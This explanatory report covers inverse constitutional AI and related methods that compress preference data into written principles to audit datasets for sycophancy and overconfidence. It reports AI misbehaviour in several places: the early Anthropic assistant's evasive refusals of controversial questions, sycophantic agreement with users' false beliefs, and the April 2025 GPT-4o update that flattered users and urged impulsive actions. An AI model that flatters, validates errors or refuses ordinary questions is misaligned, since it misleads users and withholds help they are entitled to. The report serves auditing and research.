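# Extracting written principles from preference data to detect sycophancy and overconfidence

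## Preference data, sycophancy and overconfidence

Preference data are records of choices between AI responses. A person, or sometimes another AI system, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. Developers of large language models (LLMs, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT) collect many of these choices to train and rank models. The records usually show which response was preferred, but not why.

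Since 2024, researchers have built methods that compress a dataset of choices into a short list of written rules, such as "select the more concise response". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) named the task and published a first algorithm for it in *Inverse Constitutional AI*. Developers could use these rules to check a dataset before training a model on it, and investigate if the rules include "prefer the more confident answer" or "prefer the answer that agrees with the user".

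### What a preference pair records

Preference data consists of preference pairs, each with a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response the annotator chose. Suppose a user writes that their sourdough will not rise and that the tap water must be to blame. Response A agrees, says that chlorine in tap water kills the yeast, and recommends switching to bottled water. Response B is longer and explains that tap water rarely stops a starter on its own, that a cold kitchen is a more likely cause, and that it is hard to be sure without knowing more. The annotator picks Response A.

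An annotator who prefers answer A may have picked it because it was short, sounded confident, or took the user's side, or because she believed it was correct, but the label is "A" in every case. More pairs help distinguish these reasons, since a long, confident answer will sometimes be paired with a short, hesitant one, but only to the extent that such features vary independently in the data.

Five public datasets recur in this research. They differ in who did the choosing and in what the instructions were:

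- Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type any prompt they like, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one answer, for a tie or for "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, reported about 240,000 votes by January 2024. Voters work without a grading rubric.
- HH-RLHF comes from the AI company Anthropic; "HH" stands for helpful and harmless. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose the more helpful and honest of two responses at each step. Workers who were trying to provoke bad behaviour chose the more harmful response instead. What "helpful" meant was mostly up to the workers.
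- PRISM concentrates on value-laden and controversial topics. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 participants from 75 countries, who scored up to four responses at a time on a scale of 1 to 100. Researchers can convert the scores into pairs afterwards. Participants also rated possible reasons for their choices.
- AlpacaEval here means a set of 648 pairs with, in nearly all cases, four human votes each. It goes back to Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, a project for simulating human feedback cheaply. The same name belongs to an automatic benchmark in which an LLM does the choosing.
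- Community Alignment, from Meta, holds 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, prompted a model to write four responses with deliberately diverse values for each prompt, because independently sampled responses tend to resemble each other and so give annotators little to choose between. Annotators explained their choice in writing in 44% of cases.

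### How pairs train a model

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard pipeline before proposing a shorter one. Developers start from a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. They sample pairs of responses from it and collect labels. With these they train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and one response and returns a single number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is an old statistical formula, the Bradley–Terry model:

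P(annotator chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. If A's reward is higher by 1, the probability is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the probability is 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The LLM writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the LLM close to its starting point, partly because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

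Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward can be written in terms of the probabilities of the LLM that best meets the reward-plus-penalty objective. The reward equals β × log(probability of the response under that LLM ÷ its probability under a frozen starting copy) plus a term that is the same for both responses, where β sets the strength of the penalty. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels the shared term, so a developer can put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and train the LLM directly on the pairs. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round.

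Both routes use the same inputs, texts and labels. An update towards Response A in the sourdough pair moves the model towards brevity, certainty and agreement with the user at once, and the rest of the dataset determines which of these the model carries over to new prompts. A developer who trains a reward model can probe it before reinforcement learning starts. DPO has no separate reward model, so the developer can inspect only the dataset before the LLM itself changes.

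### From principles to labels, and back

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use an LLM judge, a language model that picks the better of two responses to a prompt. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4, with a single fixed prompt, agreed with human annotators 65% of the time, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other (66%). Since people disagree about one pair in three, we shouldn't expect a list of rules to reproduce every label.

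An LLM judge can also follow written instructions, and constitutional AI builds on that. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, wanted to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles, one of which asks for the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. For each pair they drew one principle at random, showed it to a language model together with the conversation and the two responses, and turned the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" into a label. This produced 182,831 labelled comparisons. They mixed these with human labels for helpfulness, trained a reward model on the mixture and then ran reinforcement learning as usual. (An earlier stage, in which the model criticised and rewrote its own answers, also used written principles.)

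Part of their motive was transparency. RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of labels or more, and they wrote that no one can feasibly understand or summarise so much information, even when it is public. A person can read a page of principles and dispute it.

Inverse constitutional AI starts with existing preference labels and looks for a short list of principles (a constitution) that would let an LLM judge reproduce them. In constitutional AI the principles produced the labels, whereas an extracted principle is a hypothesis about why people made their choices. Several different lists may fit the same choices about equally well.

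### Sycophancy and overconfidence

Sycophancy is agreeing with or validating the user when the context calls for correction or qualification. Measurements that simply count agreement leave out that last condition, which is essential. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) includes it in its grading. An LLM judge first classifies the user's claim, for example as valid, invalid, unsupported or contested. It then places the response in one of seven classes, from strong challenge to explicit validation. A response counts as inappropriate agreement only if the claim warrants correction and the response fails to challenge it. On 299 test items, the judge matched the majority verdict of three human graders 92% of the time. If the water is not the problem, Response A in the sourdough pair is sycophantic by this standard. If the user had blamed the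 cold kitchen instead, an equally agreeable reply would have been good advice.

Overconfidence is expressing more certainty than the accuracy of the answers warrants. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take a definition from psychology that makes this a subtraction:

overconfidence = average stated confidence − share of answers that are correct

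In tests of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%, an overconfidence of 9 points. The gap varied widely between tasks. On the hardest version of a task about predicting lifespans, stated confidence was 34%, while the true probability of being right was about 10%. On science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, nearly all the models were underconfident.

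Measuring overconfidence by subtracting accuracy from confidence requires a set of answers and a way to check them. One confident wrong answer doesn't establish overconfidence, and preference pairs normally don't come with the correct answers. Annotators also usually see confidence expressed in wording, such as "this is caused by" or "this may be caused by", rather than as a percentage. A dataset can therefore show that annotators chose the more confident wording without showing whether the confidence was justified.

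A preference for confidence or agreement is not necessarily a bias, because many user claims are true and many questions have answers that a model should state flatly. Suppose that annotators know their subject and always pick the correct response, and that models hedge more when they are wrong. The confident response will then win most of the time even though nobody valued confidence, and "prefer the more confident answer" will fit the labels well. In *Feedback Forensics*, a toolkit for measuring which traits a dataset favours, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) call a trait "encouraged" if it correlates with the choices, and they do not infer cause or intent. The informative pairs for detecting bias are those in which the confident response is wrong or the user's claim is false.

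Well-founded preferences can still make a model sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims may rightly reward a model for validating them, but also teach it to associate agreement in general with reward.

### A preference in the data and a trait of the model

When annotators choose confident answers, the resulting dataset can lead to a trained model that is confident when it is wrong. An early case from Anthropic shows preference data having a similar effect on evasiveness. The assistant from the HH-RLHF work often refused controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could go on giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues traced this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests. They said the labelling procedure, in which workers picked the more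 harmful response at each step, may also have contributed.

The link between preference data and overconfidence is harder to establish. Earlier studies found that annotators sometimes favour assertiveness over truthfulness, and that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test rose by 3.7 points on average, while calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, rose by 13.1 points. But that training includes imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the preference data. Overconfidence can also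 appear without preference data. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small models became most overconfident when the reward depended on correctness alone. A model's overconfidence is therefore weak evidence that its annotators preferred confident answers. A dataset that favours confidence is a reason to test the trained model for overconfidence, but it doesn't establish that the model is overconfident.

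### The April 2025 ChatGPT rollback

The best-known failure of this kind was a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

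The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings, which can favour agreeable responses, probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said more simply that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

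The checks before release did not stop it. Automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy evaluation in its release process and released the model because of the user results. OpenAI later said this was the wrong decision.

The episode is a good but imperfect case for inspecting feedback before training. Thumbs ratings apply to single responses, not preference pairs, and OpenAI presented its diagnosis as an early assessment without saying how much each change contributed. An audit of the ratings could have shown whether users disproportionately gave a thumbs-up to agreeable responses, and whether they did so when they were wrong. But it could not have shown that the new signal would overpower the old one, because that depended on how OpenAI weighted the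 two.

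## How inverse constitutional AI turns choices into written principles

Findeis and colleagues framed inverse constitutional AI (ICAI) as an optimisation problem and proposed a five-step algorithm to solve it approximately. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, two OpenAI models from 2024 that are now several generations old, so a current model would probably give different numbers. Clifford, Amir and colleagues have since rerun the algorithm with newer models and tested a refined version, ICAI+, in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026).

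### The objective

The task is to find the constitution c that solves

maximise agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), subject to |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original labels, M is an LLM judge, and p_M(c) stands for the labels that M gives to the same pairs when its prompt contains the principles c. Agreement, or reconstruction accuracy, is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of labels match. The developer sets a limit n on the number of principles, |c|. Most of the experiments used n = 5.

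In the doctoral thesis *Evaluation techniques for frontier artificial intelligence*, Findeis (2026) places the problem within inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. In ICAI, the behaviour is a set of choices, and the reward function must be a list of sentences a person can read.

The judge M is part of the objective, so the best constitution for GPT-4o need not be the best one for another model.

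Findeis and colleagues describe the task as compression. Instead of 65 pairs of often long responses, a developer reads a constitution of five sentences, each about ten words long. The compression is lossy. When the judge uses the constitution to reconstruct the labels for the unlabelled pairs, it gets some wrong, because annotators weigh several considerations at once and make exceptions, and a few short rules can't capture all of that. A longer list loses less information, but it takes longer to read and begins to fit accidents of the sample. Findeis and colleagues accept that an ordinary reward model may be the better choice when only accuracy matters.

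Solving the problem exactly would take a lot of computation, because 100 candidate principles can form about 75 million sets of five, and the judge would have to relabel the whole dataset under each set. The algorithm instead scores each candidate separately and keeps the best ones.

### The five steps on twelve preference pairs

Suppose a cooking website has twelve preference pairs, and the developer wants a constitution of at most two principles. Pair 1 is the sourdough pair from the previous section, where the annotator chose the short, certain reply that blamed the tap water. The other eleven pairs answer similar kitchen questions. The pairs and the votes below are imaginary.

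In step 1, generation, an LLM reads one pair of responses at a time, is shown which one the annotator selected, and proposes rules that might explain the choice. Each rule has at most ten words and starts with "Select the response that". By default, the LLM gets two prompts for each pair. One is neutral. In the other, the researchers tell the LLM that the annotator was looking for bad responses, to keep them away from users, and ask for rules that pick out something bad. They added this fiction because a single prompt rarely produced a good mix of positive and negative rules, and an audit for bias depends on the negative ones.

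For the sourdough pair, the neutral prompt might yield "select the response that agrees with the user's explanation" and "select the response that mentions chlorine in tap water". The negative prompt might yield "select the response that sounds certain without evidence" and "select the response that is too brief". With two rules per prompt, the twelve pairs produce 48 candidates.

Many of these candidates are near-duplicates, because the LLM wrote the rules for each pair separately. Step 2 therefore clusters them. An embedding model converts each candidate into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the candidates into k groups. It starts from k provisional centres, assigns each candidate to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Findeis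 chose k-means for its simplicity. With k = 5, the cooking candidates might fall into groups about certainty, agreement, length, exact quantities and tap water.

In step 3, the algorithm picks one candidate at random from each cluster and drops the rest. For example, the certainty cluster might contain "sounds more certain", "avoids hedging" and "names one clear cause", and the algorithm might keep only "sounds more certain".

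Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, reran the algorithm and criticised these early steps. They found that the LLM often wrote rules that were too specific to the pair it was given. One rule was to choose the response that engages with the user's interest in Sahawiq, a hot sauce. Because one rule is drawn at random to represent each cluster, a rule like this can be chosen over a more general one, and no later step rewrites it.

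Step 4 tests the surviving candidates. An annotator model receives each pair without its label, together with a list of principles, and answers "A", "B" or "None" for every principle. "None" means that the principle is not relevant to the pair. Putting many principles into one request saves money, at the risk that one answer influences the next. Findeis and colleagues expected this effect to be small for comparisons and judged their results reliable enough. The algorithm then checks each vote against the annotator's label:

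| Select the response that… | Correct | Incorrect | Not relevant | Correct − incorrect | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sounds more certain | 8 | 2 | 2 | +6 | kept |
| agrees with the user's explanation | 4 | 0 | 8 | +4 | kept |
| gives exact quantities | 3 | 2 | 7 | +1 | third, so over the limit |
| mentions chlorine in tap water | 1 | 0 | 11 | +1 | too rarely relevant |
| is more concise | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | no better than chance |

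In step 5, the algorithm discards principles that don't help to reproduce the labels, which removes the rule about concision. It also discards principles that are relevant to less than 10% of the pairs, the default minimum. This removes the chlorine rule, which applies to one pair in twelve, or 8%. The algorithm ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes and returns the top n. It can also group the best-ranked principles again and keep only the highest-ranked one from each group, to avoid repetition in the final list.

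The ranking score combines relevance with principle accuracy:

correct − incorrect = number of pairs × relevance × (2 × principle accuracy − 1)

For the certainty rule this gives 12 × 10/12 × (2 × 0.8 − 1) = 6. The agreement rule ranks lower, even though it was never wrong, because it applied to only four pairs. The ranking favours weak tendencies that apply to many pairs over strong ones that apply to few. On a dataset of 1,000 pairs, a rule that always applies and is right 56% of the time scores +120, while a rule that applies to 110 pairs and is right every time scores +110.

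This matters for sycophancy because only some users state a belief, and only some of those beliefs are wrong. If users state a mistaken belief in 5% of the pairs, a principle about going along with mistaken beliefs falls below the default floor, however reliably annotators reward it. Findeis and colleagues raise a similar concern about social and cultural biases, which often affect only a small part of a dataset, and recommend looking beyond the top principles to find them. A developer worried about sycophancy should lower the floor or read the vote counts before the filter removes anything.

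### From the constitution back to labels

To check the constitution, the judge labels pairs using a prompt that contains it. The standard instruction is to follow the rules where they apply and choose at random where they don't.

In the cooking example, the constitution consists of the certainty rule and the agreement rule. The judge should get pairs 1 to 8 right, because the chosen response is the more certain one and the agreement rule either favors it too or doesn't apply. The judge also gets pair 11 right, where both responses are equally certain, by picking the one that agrees with the user. It gets pair 10 wrong, because the annotator chose the more hesitant answer to a question about whether dough left out overnight is safe. The result is uncertain for pair 9, where the two rules favor different responses and the constitution doesn't rank them, and for pair 12, where neither rule applies.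 The reconstruction accuracy is therefore between 9 and 11 out of 12, or 75% to 92%.

A real judge is unlikely to choose at random in such cases. Findeis and colleagues say their standard prompt lets the model fill gaps in the constitution with what it has learned about human preferences. For experiments on differences between individual people, they wrote a stricter prompt that forbids the judge to follow its own opinion. Reconstruction accuracy therefore partly measures the judge, as Clifford and colleagues also argue.

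### Recovering planted rules

The simplest check is to plant known rules in a dataset and see whether the algorithm finds them. Findeis and colleagues built three synthetic datasets of 30 pairs, with three rules each and ten pairs per rule:

- The orthogonal set follows rules on which people and models should have no strong view: cats over dogs, green over blue, lemon ice cream over raspberry.
- The aligned set follows rules that nearly everyone accepts: truthful over false, helpful over useless, polite over rude.
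- The unaligned set contains the same pairs as the aligned set with every label flipped, so that the false, useless or rude response wins.

The preference pairs that encode the rule about cats came from GPT-3.5-Turbo, which wrote funny stories about a person with a cat and about a person with a dog. A neutral request for a pet story then replaced both prompts, and the cat story was labelled as the chosen one. For the rule about truth, one response correctly named the capital of the United States and the other gave a made-up reason why it is Paris.

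GPT-3.5-Turbo also carried out all the steps and acted as the judge. Averaged over six runs, it reproduced these shares of the labels:

| Dataset | Judge without a constitution | Judge with the extracted constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | 38% | 87% |
| Aligned | 100% | 92% |
| Unaligned | 0% | 84% |

The principles often resembled the planted rules. The best constitution for the unaligned set included principles favoring responses that lack enthusiasm, have a negative or dismissive tone, and provide inaccurate information. It also included one favoring incorrect details about the US capital, which is more a description of ten particular pairs than a general rule.

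The best constitution for the orthogonal set favours cats and lemon ice cream, as planted, but two of its five principles favour blue, although the stated rule was green over blue. If the labels favoured green, a judge that followed those two principles would get all ten colour pairs wrong, yet the best run reproduced 29 of the 30 labels. The most likely explanation is that the labels favoured blue, so the algorithm recovered the preference correctly and the written description reversed the rule.

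These results show that the procedure can work under easy conditions. The ten pairs for each rule are very similar, and the two responses in each pair differ in an obvious way. The judge was also tested on the same 30 pairs from which the algorithm had extracted the principles, so principles that fit only those pairs would also have scored well.

### AlpacaEval with original and flipped labels

The test on AlpacaEval used real human choices and kept extraction and testing apart. Findeis and colleagues took the majority vote of the human annotators as the label for each pair, extracted constitutions from 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. GPT-4o wrote the constitutions, and both GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo used them as judges. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every label flipped, so that the response most people had rejected now counted as the chosen one. They also reran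 the flipped version on the full dataset, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing. The averages over six runs were:

| Labels | Test pairs | Judge | Without a constitution | With a constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 65% | 67% |
| Original | 65 | GPT-4o | 73% | 68% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 36% | 39% |
| Flipped | 65 | GPT-4o | 27% | 66% |
| Flipped | 324 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 46% | 54% |
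| Flipped | 324 | GPT-4o | 34% | 61% |

The GPT-4o judge did slightly worse on the original labels with the constitution than without it. Findeis and colleagues suspect that it concentrated on the five short rules instead of making a more nuanced decision.

High accuracy in reconstructing the original labels is weak evidence for a constitution when the judge already shares the annotators' preferences. OpenAI had probably trained the judge, GPT-4o, on preferences much like these, and it reproduced 73% of the labels without a constitution. Given a useless constitution, it could score almost the same by making the choices it would have made anyway. Even an excellent one could hardly raise the score, because people disagree on many of the remaining labels.

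Henneking and Beger measured how far a judge gets with a list that has nothing to do with the data. Alongside each extracted constitution, they tested one with irrelevant rules such as preferring cats to dogs. They used three datasets:

| Dataset | Test pairs | Extracted constitution | Irrelevant constitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs, with the chosen response rewritten to follow a known principle | 50 | 92% | 62.5% |
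| UltraFeedback, a dataset with rated responses, limited to pairs whose ratings differ by at least 2 points out of 5 | 500 | 71% | 47% |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness pairs, unchanged | 500 | 61% | 57% |

On the unchanged HH-RLHF pairs, the extracted principles beat an irrelevant constitution, made up of rules about cats and dogs, by only 4 points. Most of what looked like reconstruction there was the judge's existing preferences or chance. This is partly because the two responses in these pairs often differ very little. On the rewritten pairs, the irrelevant constitution did better than chance, and Henneking and Beger suggest that the judge was reluctant to pick harmful responses even when told to consider only the rules. Reconstruction accuracy is hard to interpret without the score of an irrelevant constitution, which takes little work to report.

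Flipping the labels removes this problem, because the judge now scores worse if it follows its own preferences. GPT-4o's agreement with the flipped labels rose from 27% to 66% when it was given a constitution, and the information behind that rise must have come from the constitution's principles. Having principles would not have been enough by itself, since GPT-4o reached only 30% when Findeis and colleagues had it invent its own for each pair without seeing any labels.

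The rerun on the full dataset also showed a gain, but of 28 points instead of 39. The small test was noisy, since individual GPT-4o runs with a constitution ranged from 54% to 72%, and a single label among 65 pairs changes the score by 1.5 points. The 65 test pairs also seem to have been easier than average, because GPT-4o without a constitution agreed with 73% of their original labels, compared with about 66% in the larger sample.

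A judge could do well on the flipped-label test by following a single instruction to choose the worse response. Findeis and colleagues computed this baseline by reversing GPT-4o's unaided choices, which scored 72% on the flipped labels, more than the constitutions did. They also suggest that a few contrary principles may put the judge into an "opposite persona" that picks the worse response even in pairs that no principle covers. The constitution that scored best on flipped labels is consistent with this, since it included "contains incorrect or nonsensical logic" and "uses simpler, less engaging language". The test therefore shows that the judge learned something from the list of principles, but not that each principle describes the data. The orthogonal set is more informative on this point, because reversing the judge's unaided choices there scores only 62%, compared with 87% with the constitution,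 but it has just 30 artificial pairs.

GPT-3.5-Turbo received the same constitutions as GPT-4o but reached only 39% on the smaller flipped test, so a low score can mean that the judge can't follow the rules rather than that the rules are wrong. Two Anthropic models did better. With one GPT-4o constitution for the flipped labels, Claude 3 Opus rose from 24% to 59% and Claude 3 Haiku from 37% to 60%, while GPT-4o reached 70%. Models with different training evidently interpreted the principles similarly, though with some loss of accuracy.

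Findeis and colleagues also compared the constitutions with PairRM, a small conventional reward model that they fine-tuned on the same pairs. It reached 69% on the original labels, about the same as GPT-4o with a constitution, but only 38% on the flipped labels, or 50% when trained on the larger flipped sample. A constitution can change a judge's choices with a few dozen examples, whereas a reward model needs many more to override its earlier training. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model would outperform the constitution if it had enough data.

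On the original labels, three of the six runs produced principles favouring verbose or redundant responses. Few annotators would have given "includes redundant information" as their reason for choosing a response, but the principle is still useful to an auditor because a reward model could learn the same pattern from these labels. Findeis and colleagues then tested a list of possibly biased principles, including one about taking a definitive stance.

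### Constitutions for single users and groups

A constitution can also summarise the choices of one person or group, but the samples are then very small. Findeis and colleagues extracted three principles for each of two Chatbot Arena users with different preferences, one with 12 votes and one with 9. The principles raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the same votes that had produced them from 83% to 93% for the first user and from 89% to 94% for the second, gains of about one vote and half a vote. One of the first user's principles concerned giving context about the word "plagiarism". The researchers had asked for specific rules, but we can learn little about the person from a rule that restates one pair.

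Kirk and colleagues had reported that participants born in one region ranked Mistral 7B unusually high in the PRISM data, but did not explain why. Findeis and colleagues extracted constitutions from 30 pairs in which this group had preferred Mistral's response. The principles repeatedly favored concise responses that avoided repetition. GPT-4o's accuracy on those pairs rose from 58% to 77% with these constitutions, but was only 50% with constitutions from a group in another region, which had disliked Llama 2 7B. Again, there was no separate test set, but concision is a plausible explanation for the first group's ranking and could be tested on new pairs.

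An experiment on HH-RLHF did use new pairs. The researchers used GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, to extract constitutions separately from 100 helpfulness pairs and 100 harmlessness pairs, then used each constitution to label 1,000 new pairs of both kinds. Each constitution improved the judge's labels for its own kind of pair but transferred poorly to the other kind. All the harmlessness constitutions contained principles against promoting illegal actions, and the helpfulness ones often covered a helpful tone and engaging the user.

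### Removing one step at a time

To find out which parts of the algorithm matter, Findeis and colleagues changed or removed them one at a time. GPT-3.5-Turbo ran the synthetic experiments and GPT-4o the one on AlpacaEval. The table gives average reconstruction accuracy over six runs:

| Version | Orthogonal | Aligned | Unaligned | AlpacaEval, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full algorithm | 87% | 92% | 84% | 66% |
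| One neutral prompt, one principle per pair | 82% | 89% | 63% | 66% |
| Five pairs per generation prompt | 83% | 98% | 69% | 72% |
| No removal of duplicates | 80% | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| No testing or filtering | 52% | 69% | 31% | 41% |

Dropping testing and filtering reduced accuracy by far the most, by between 23 and 53 points. Without these steps, the algorithm drew its final principles at random from the clustered candidates. The drop is unsurprising because each candidate is a guess about one pair, and the negative prompt produces rules that favour bad responses even when the annotators preferred good ones. Only the vote count separates the rules that hold across the dataset from those that merely sound plausible. A developer who asks a chatbot to read a few preference pairs and explain what the annotators wanted is in effect skipping testing and filtering too.

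The other changes had smaller and less consistent effects, and many of the differences are within the variation between runs. Using one neutral prompt lowered accuracy most on the unaligned set, where the algorithm has to produce unflattering rules, but the results there had a standard deviation of 31 points. Showing the LLM five pairs at once raised accuracy on two datasets and lowered it on two. Leaving duplicates in lowered accuracy on the orthogonal set, where the judge needs three unrelated rules and a repeated one wastes a place on the list. It raised accuracy on the flipped AlpacaEval labels, and Findeis and colleagues think repetition may make a judge more likely to follow rules it would normally reject. They still recommend usually removing duplicates, because this cuts costs and makes the list easier to read.

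Accuracy also depends on the length of the list. On the orthogonal set, it was 52% with one principle, 75% with three, 87% with five and 90% with ten. There were only three rules to find, so three principles would have been enough in theory, but the algorithm didn't reliably produce one for each rule until it was allowed more than three.

The number of rules behind a real dataset is unknown, so Findeis advises increasing the number of principles and clusters only until the gains level off, and expects datasets that reflect more varied motives to need more of both. With too few clusters, a good principle may not be picked in the random draw in step 3 and so never be tested. Trying different settings is inexpensive, since one run on the 65 AlpacaEval training pairs, including the evaluation, cost about $2.20 at the time.

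## Other ways to find the principles

ICAI can only return rules that an LLM guessed from single preference pairs, so its results depend heavily on that first step. Several groups have changed that step.

### Refining ICAI's guesses

Henneking and Beger, who had criticised ICAI for its overly specific rules, tried two remedies. Their first version prompts for more general rules and represents each cluster by the candidate nearest its centre instead of a random one. A rule about hot sauce probably sits at the edge of its cluster, so it is less likely to be chosen over a more general rule.

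Their second version groups the preference pairs before the LLM writes any rules. It embeds both responses in each pair and subtracts one embedding from the other, assuming that pairs decided by the same rule differ in a similar way. Three embedding models do this separately for content, style and sentiment. The algorithm then picks sets of three similar pairs and asks the LLM for rules that fit all three. On data with planted rules, at least two of the three pairs in each of the best sets shared a rule.

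The gains were small. On UltraFeedback, reconstruction accuracy rose from 71% to 74% with the first version and 76% with the second. On the unchanged HH-RLHF pairs, all three algorithms scored about 61%. The first version's UltraFeedback score rose to 77% when its prompt included the responses' numerical ratings, which show how much better one response is than the other. Adding the ratings therefore helped about as much as the more elaborate clustering.

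ICAI+, the refinement by Clifford and colleagues, first tests each candidate rule on a small sample and drops those that rarely apply or are often wrong. It then prompts the LLM to rewrite middling rules, using examples where each rule succeeded and failed. Across three datasets and six models, average accuracy with an LLM judge rose from 64.5% to 65.5%, a gain smaller than the margin of error on either figure.

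Other variants change the explanations the LLM derives its rules from. *Democratic ICAI* (Kingslin, Natekar and colleagues, 2026) has several LLM personas debate each comparison, then extracts principles from their competing rationales. On two benchmarks of creative tasks, these principles predicted preferences better on average than those of earlier methods, and LLM annotators preferred the resulting constitutions. Creative tasks are a poor test for sycophancy and overconfidence, though, because they seldom have a correct answer. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) describes a version of ICAI that uses the reasons annotators gave for their own choices. These reasons are more direct evidence than an LLM's guess, but people often misjudge their own motives, and few would write that they chose a response because it flattered them.

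### Measurable and expressed preferences

Even with better guesses, no method can extract a principle from a dataset if the two responses in each pair never differ in the way the principle describes. If both responses to the sourdough question had blamed the tap water, for example, the annotator's choice would not have shown whether she likes agreement.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes measurable preferences from expressed preferences. A feature is a measurable preference if it differs between the responses often enough for the dataset to reveal a preference about it. It is an expressed preference if it predicts which response the annotator chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can look for them before paying for labels.

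How developers generate responses strongly affects what they can measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 models, and they differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's deliberately diverse responses differ more in substance, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

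The first step in an audit of sycophancy is to check whether some responses correct users' false beliefs while others go along with them. If the model that wrote the responses always went along with those beliefs, the lack of a principle about agreement is not evidence that annotators don't care about it. The model may also stay sycophantic after training, because nothing in the data rewards correcting users.

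### How WIMHF finds features

Movva and colleagues built their method, WIMHF (named after the paper's title), around this distinction. It has three steps and uses the labels only in the last one.

In the first step, an embedding model converts each response into 1,536 numbers. Subtracting Response B's numbers from Response A's gives a list d that describes how the two differ, but no single number in it means "more certain" or "more formal". A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, translates this list into a few numbers that are easier to interpret. Leaving out some details, it computes

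z = keep-largest(W × d)

reconstruction of d = V × z

The encoder, W, turns the 1,536 differences into 32 values, called features. The network then sets all but the largest to zero, keeping about four per pair on average. The decoder, V, rebuilds the original list, d, from those. Training adjusts W and V to make the reconstruction as close to d as possible. With so few values per pair, the reconstruction is best when each feature captures a difference that recurs in many pairs.

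If a feature stands for hedging, for example, a positive value means Response A hedges more, a negative value means Response B does, and zero means the two don't differ noticeably. For the sourdough pair, the hedging feature would be negative, a feature for brevity might be positive, and most of the other 30 would be zero.

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders to study the inner workings of LLMs often need tens of thousands of features. Movva and colleagues found that using more than 32 features for preference pairs mostly produced duplicates. They train a new autoencoder for each dataset.

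The autoencoder takes the responses as input, but not the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that including the prompt did not consistently improve predictions, perhaps because responses usually reveal what the user asked. Leaving it out could still make sycophancy harder to detect, since whether a response agrees with the user depends on what the user said. A feature can capture phrases such as "you're right", but blaming the tap water rather than a cold kitchen looks like a difference in topic unless one knows which explanation the user proposed.

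In the second step, an LLM describes each feature in words. It reads five pairs with very high values for the feature, this time including the prompts, and describes what distinguishes the responses. It does this five times with different examples. To test each description, a second LLM reads 300 other pairs and decides which response fits the description better, or whether neither does. The correlation between these verdicts and the feature's values is the description's fidelity. WIMHF keeps the best description of each feature, and drops the feature if even that description has no statistically significant correlation.

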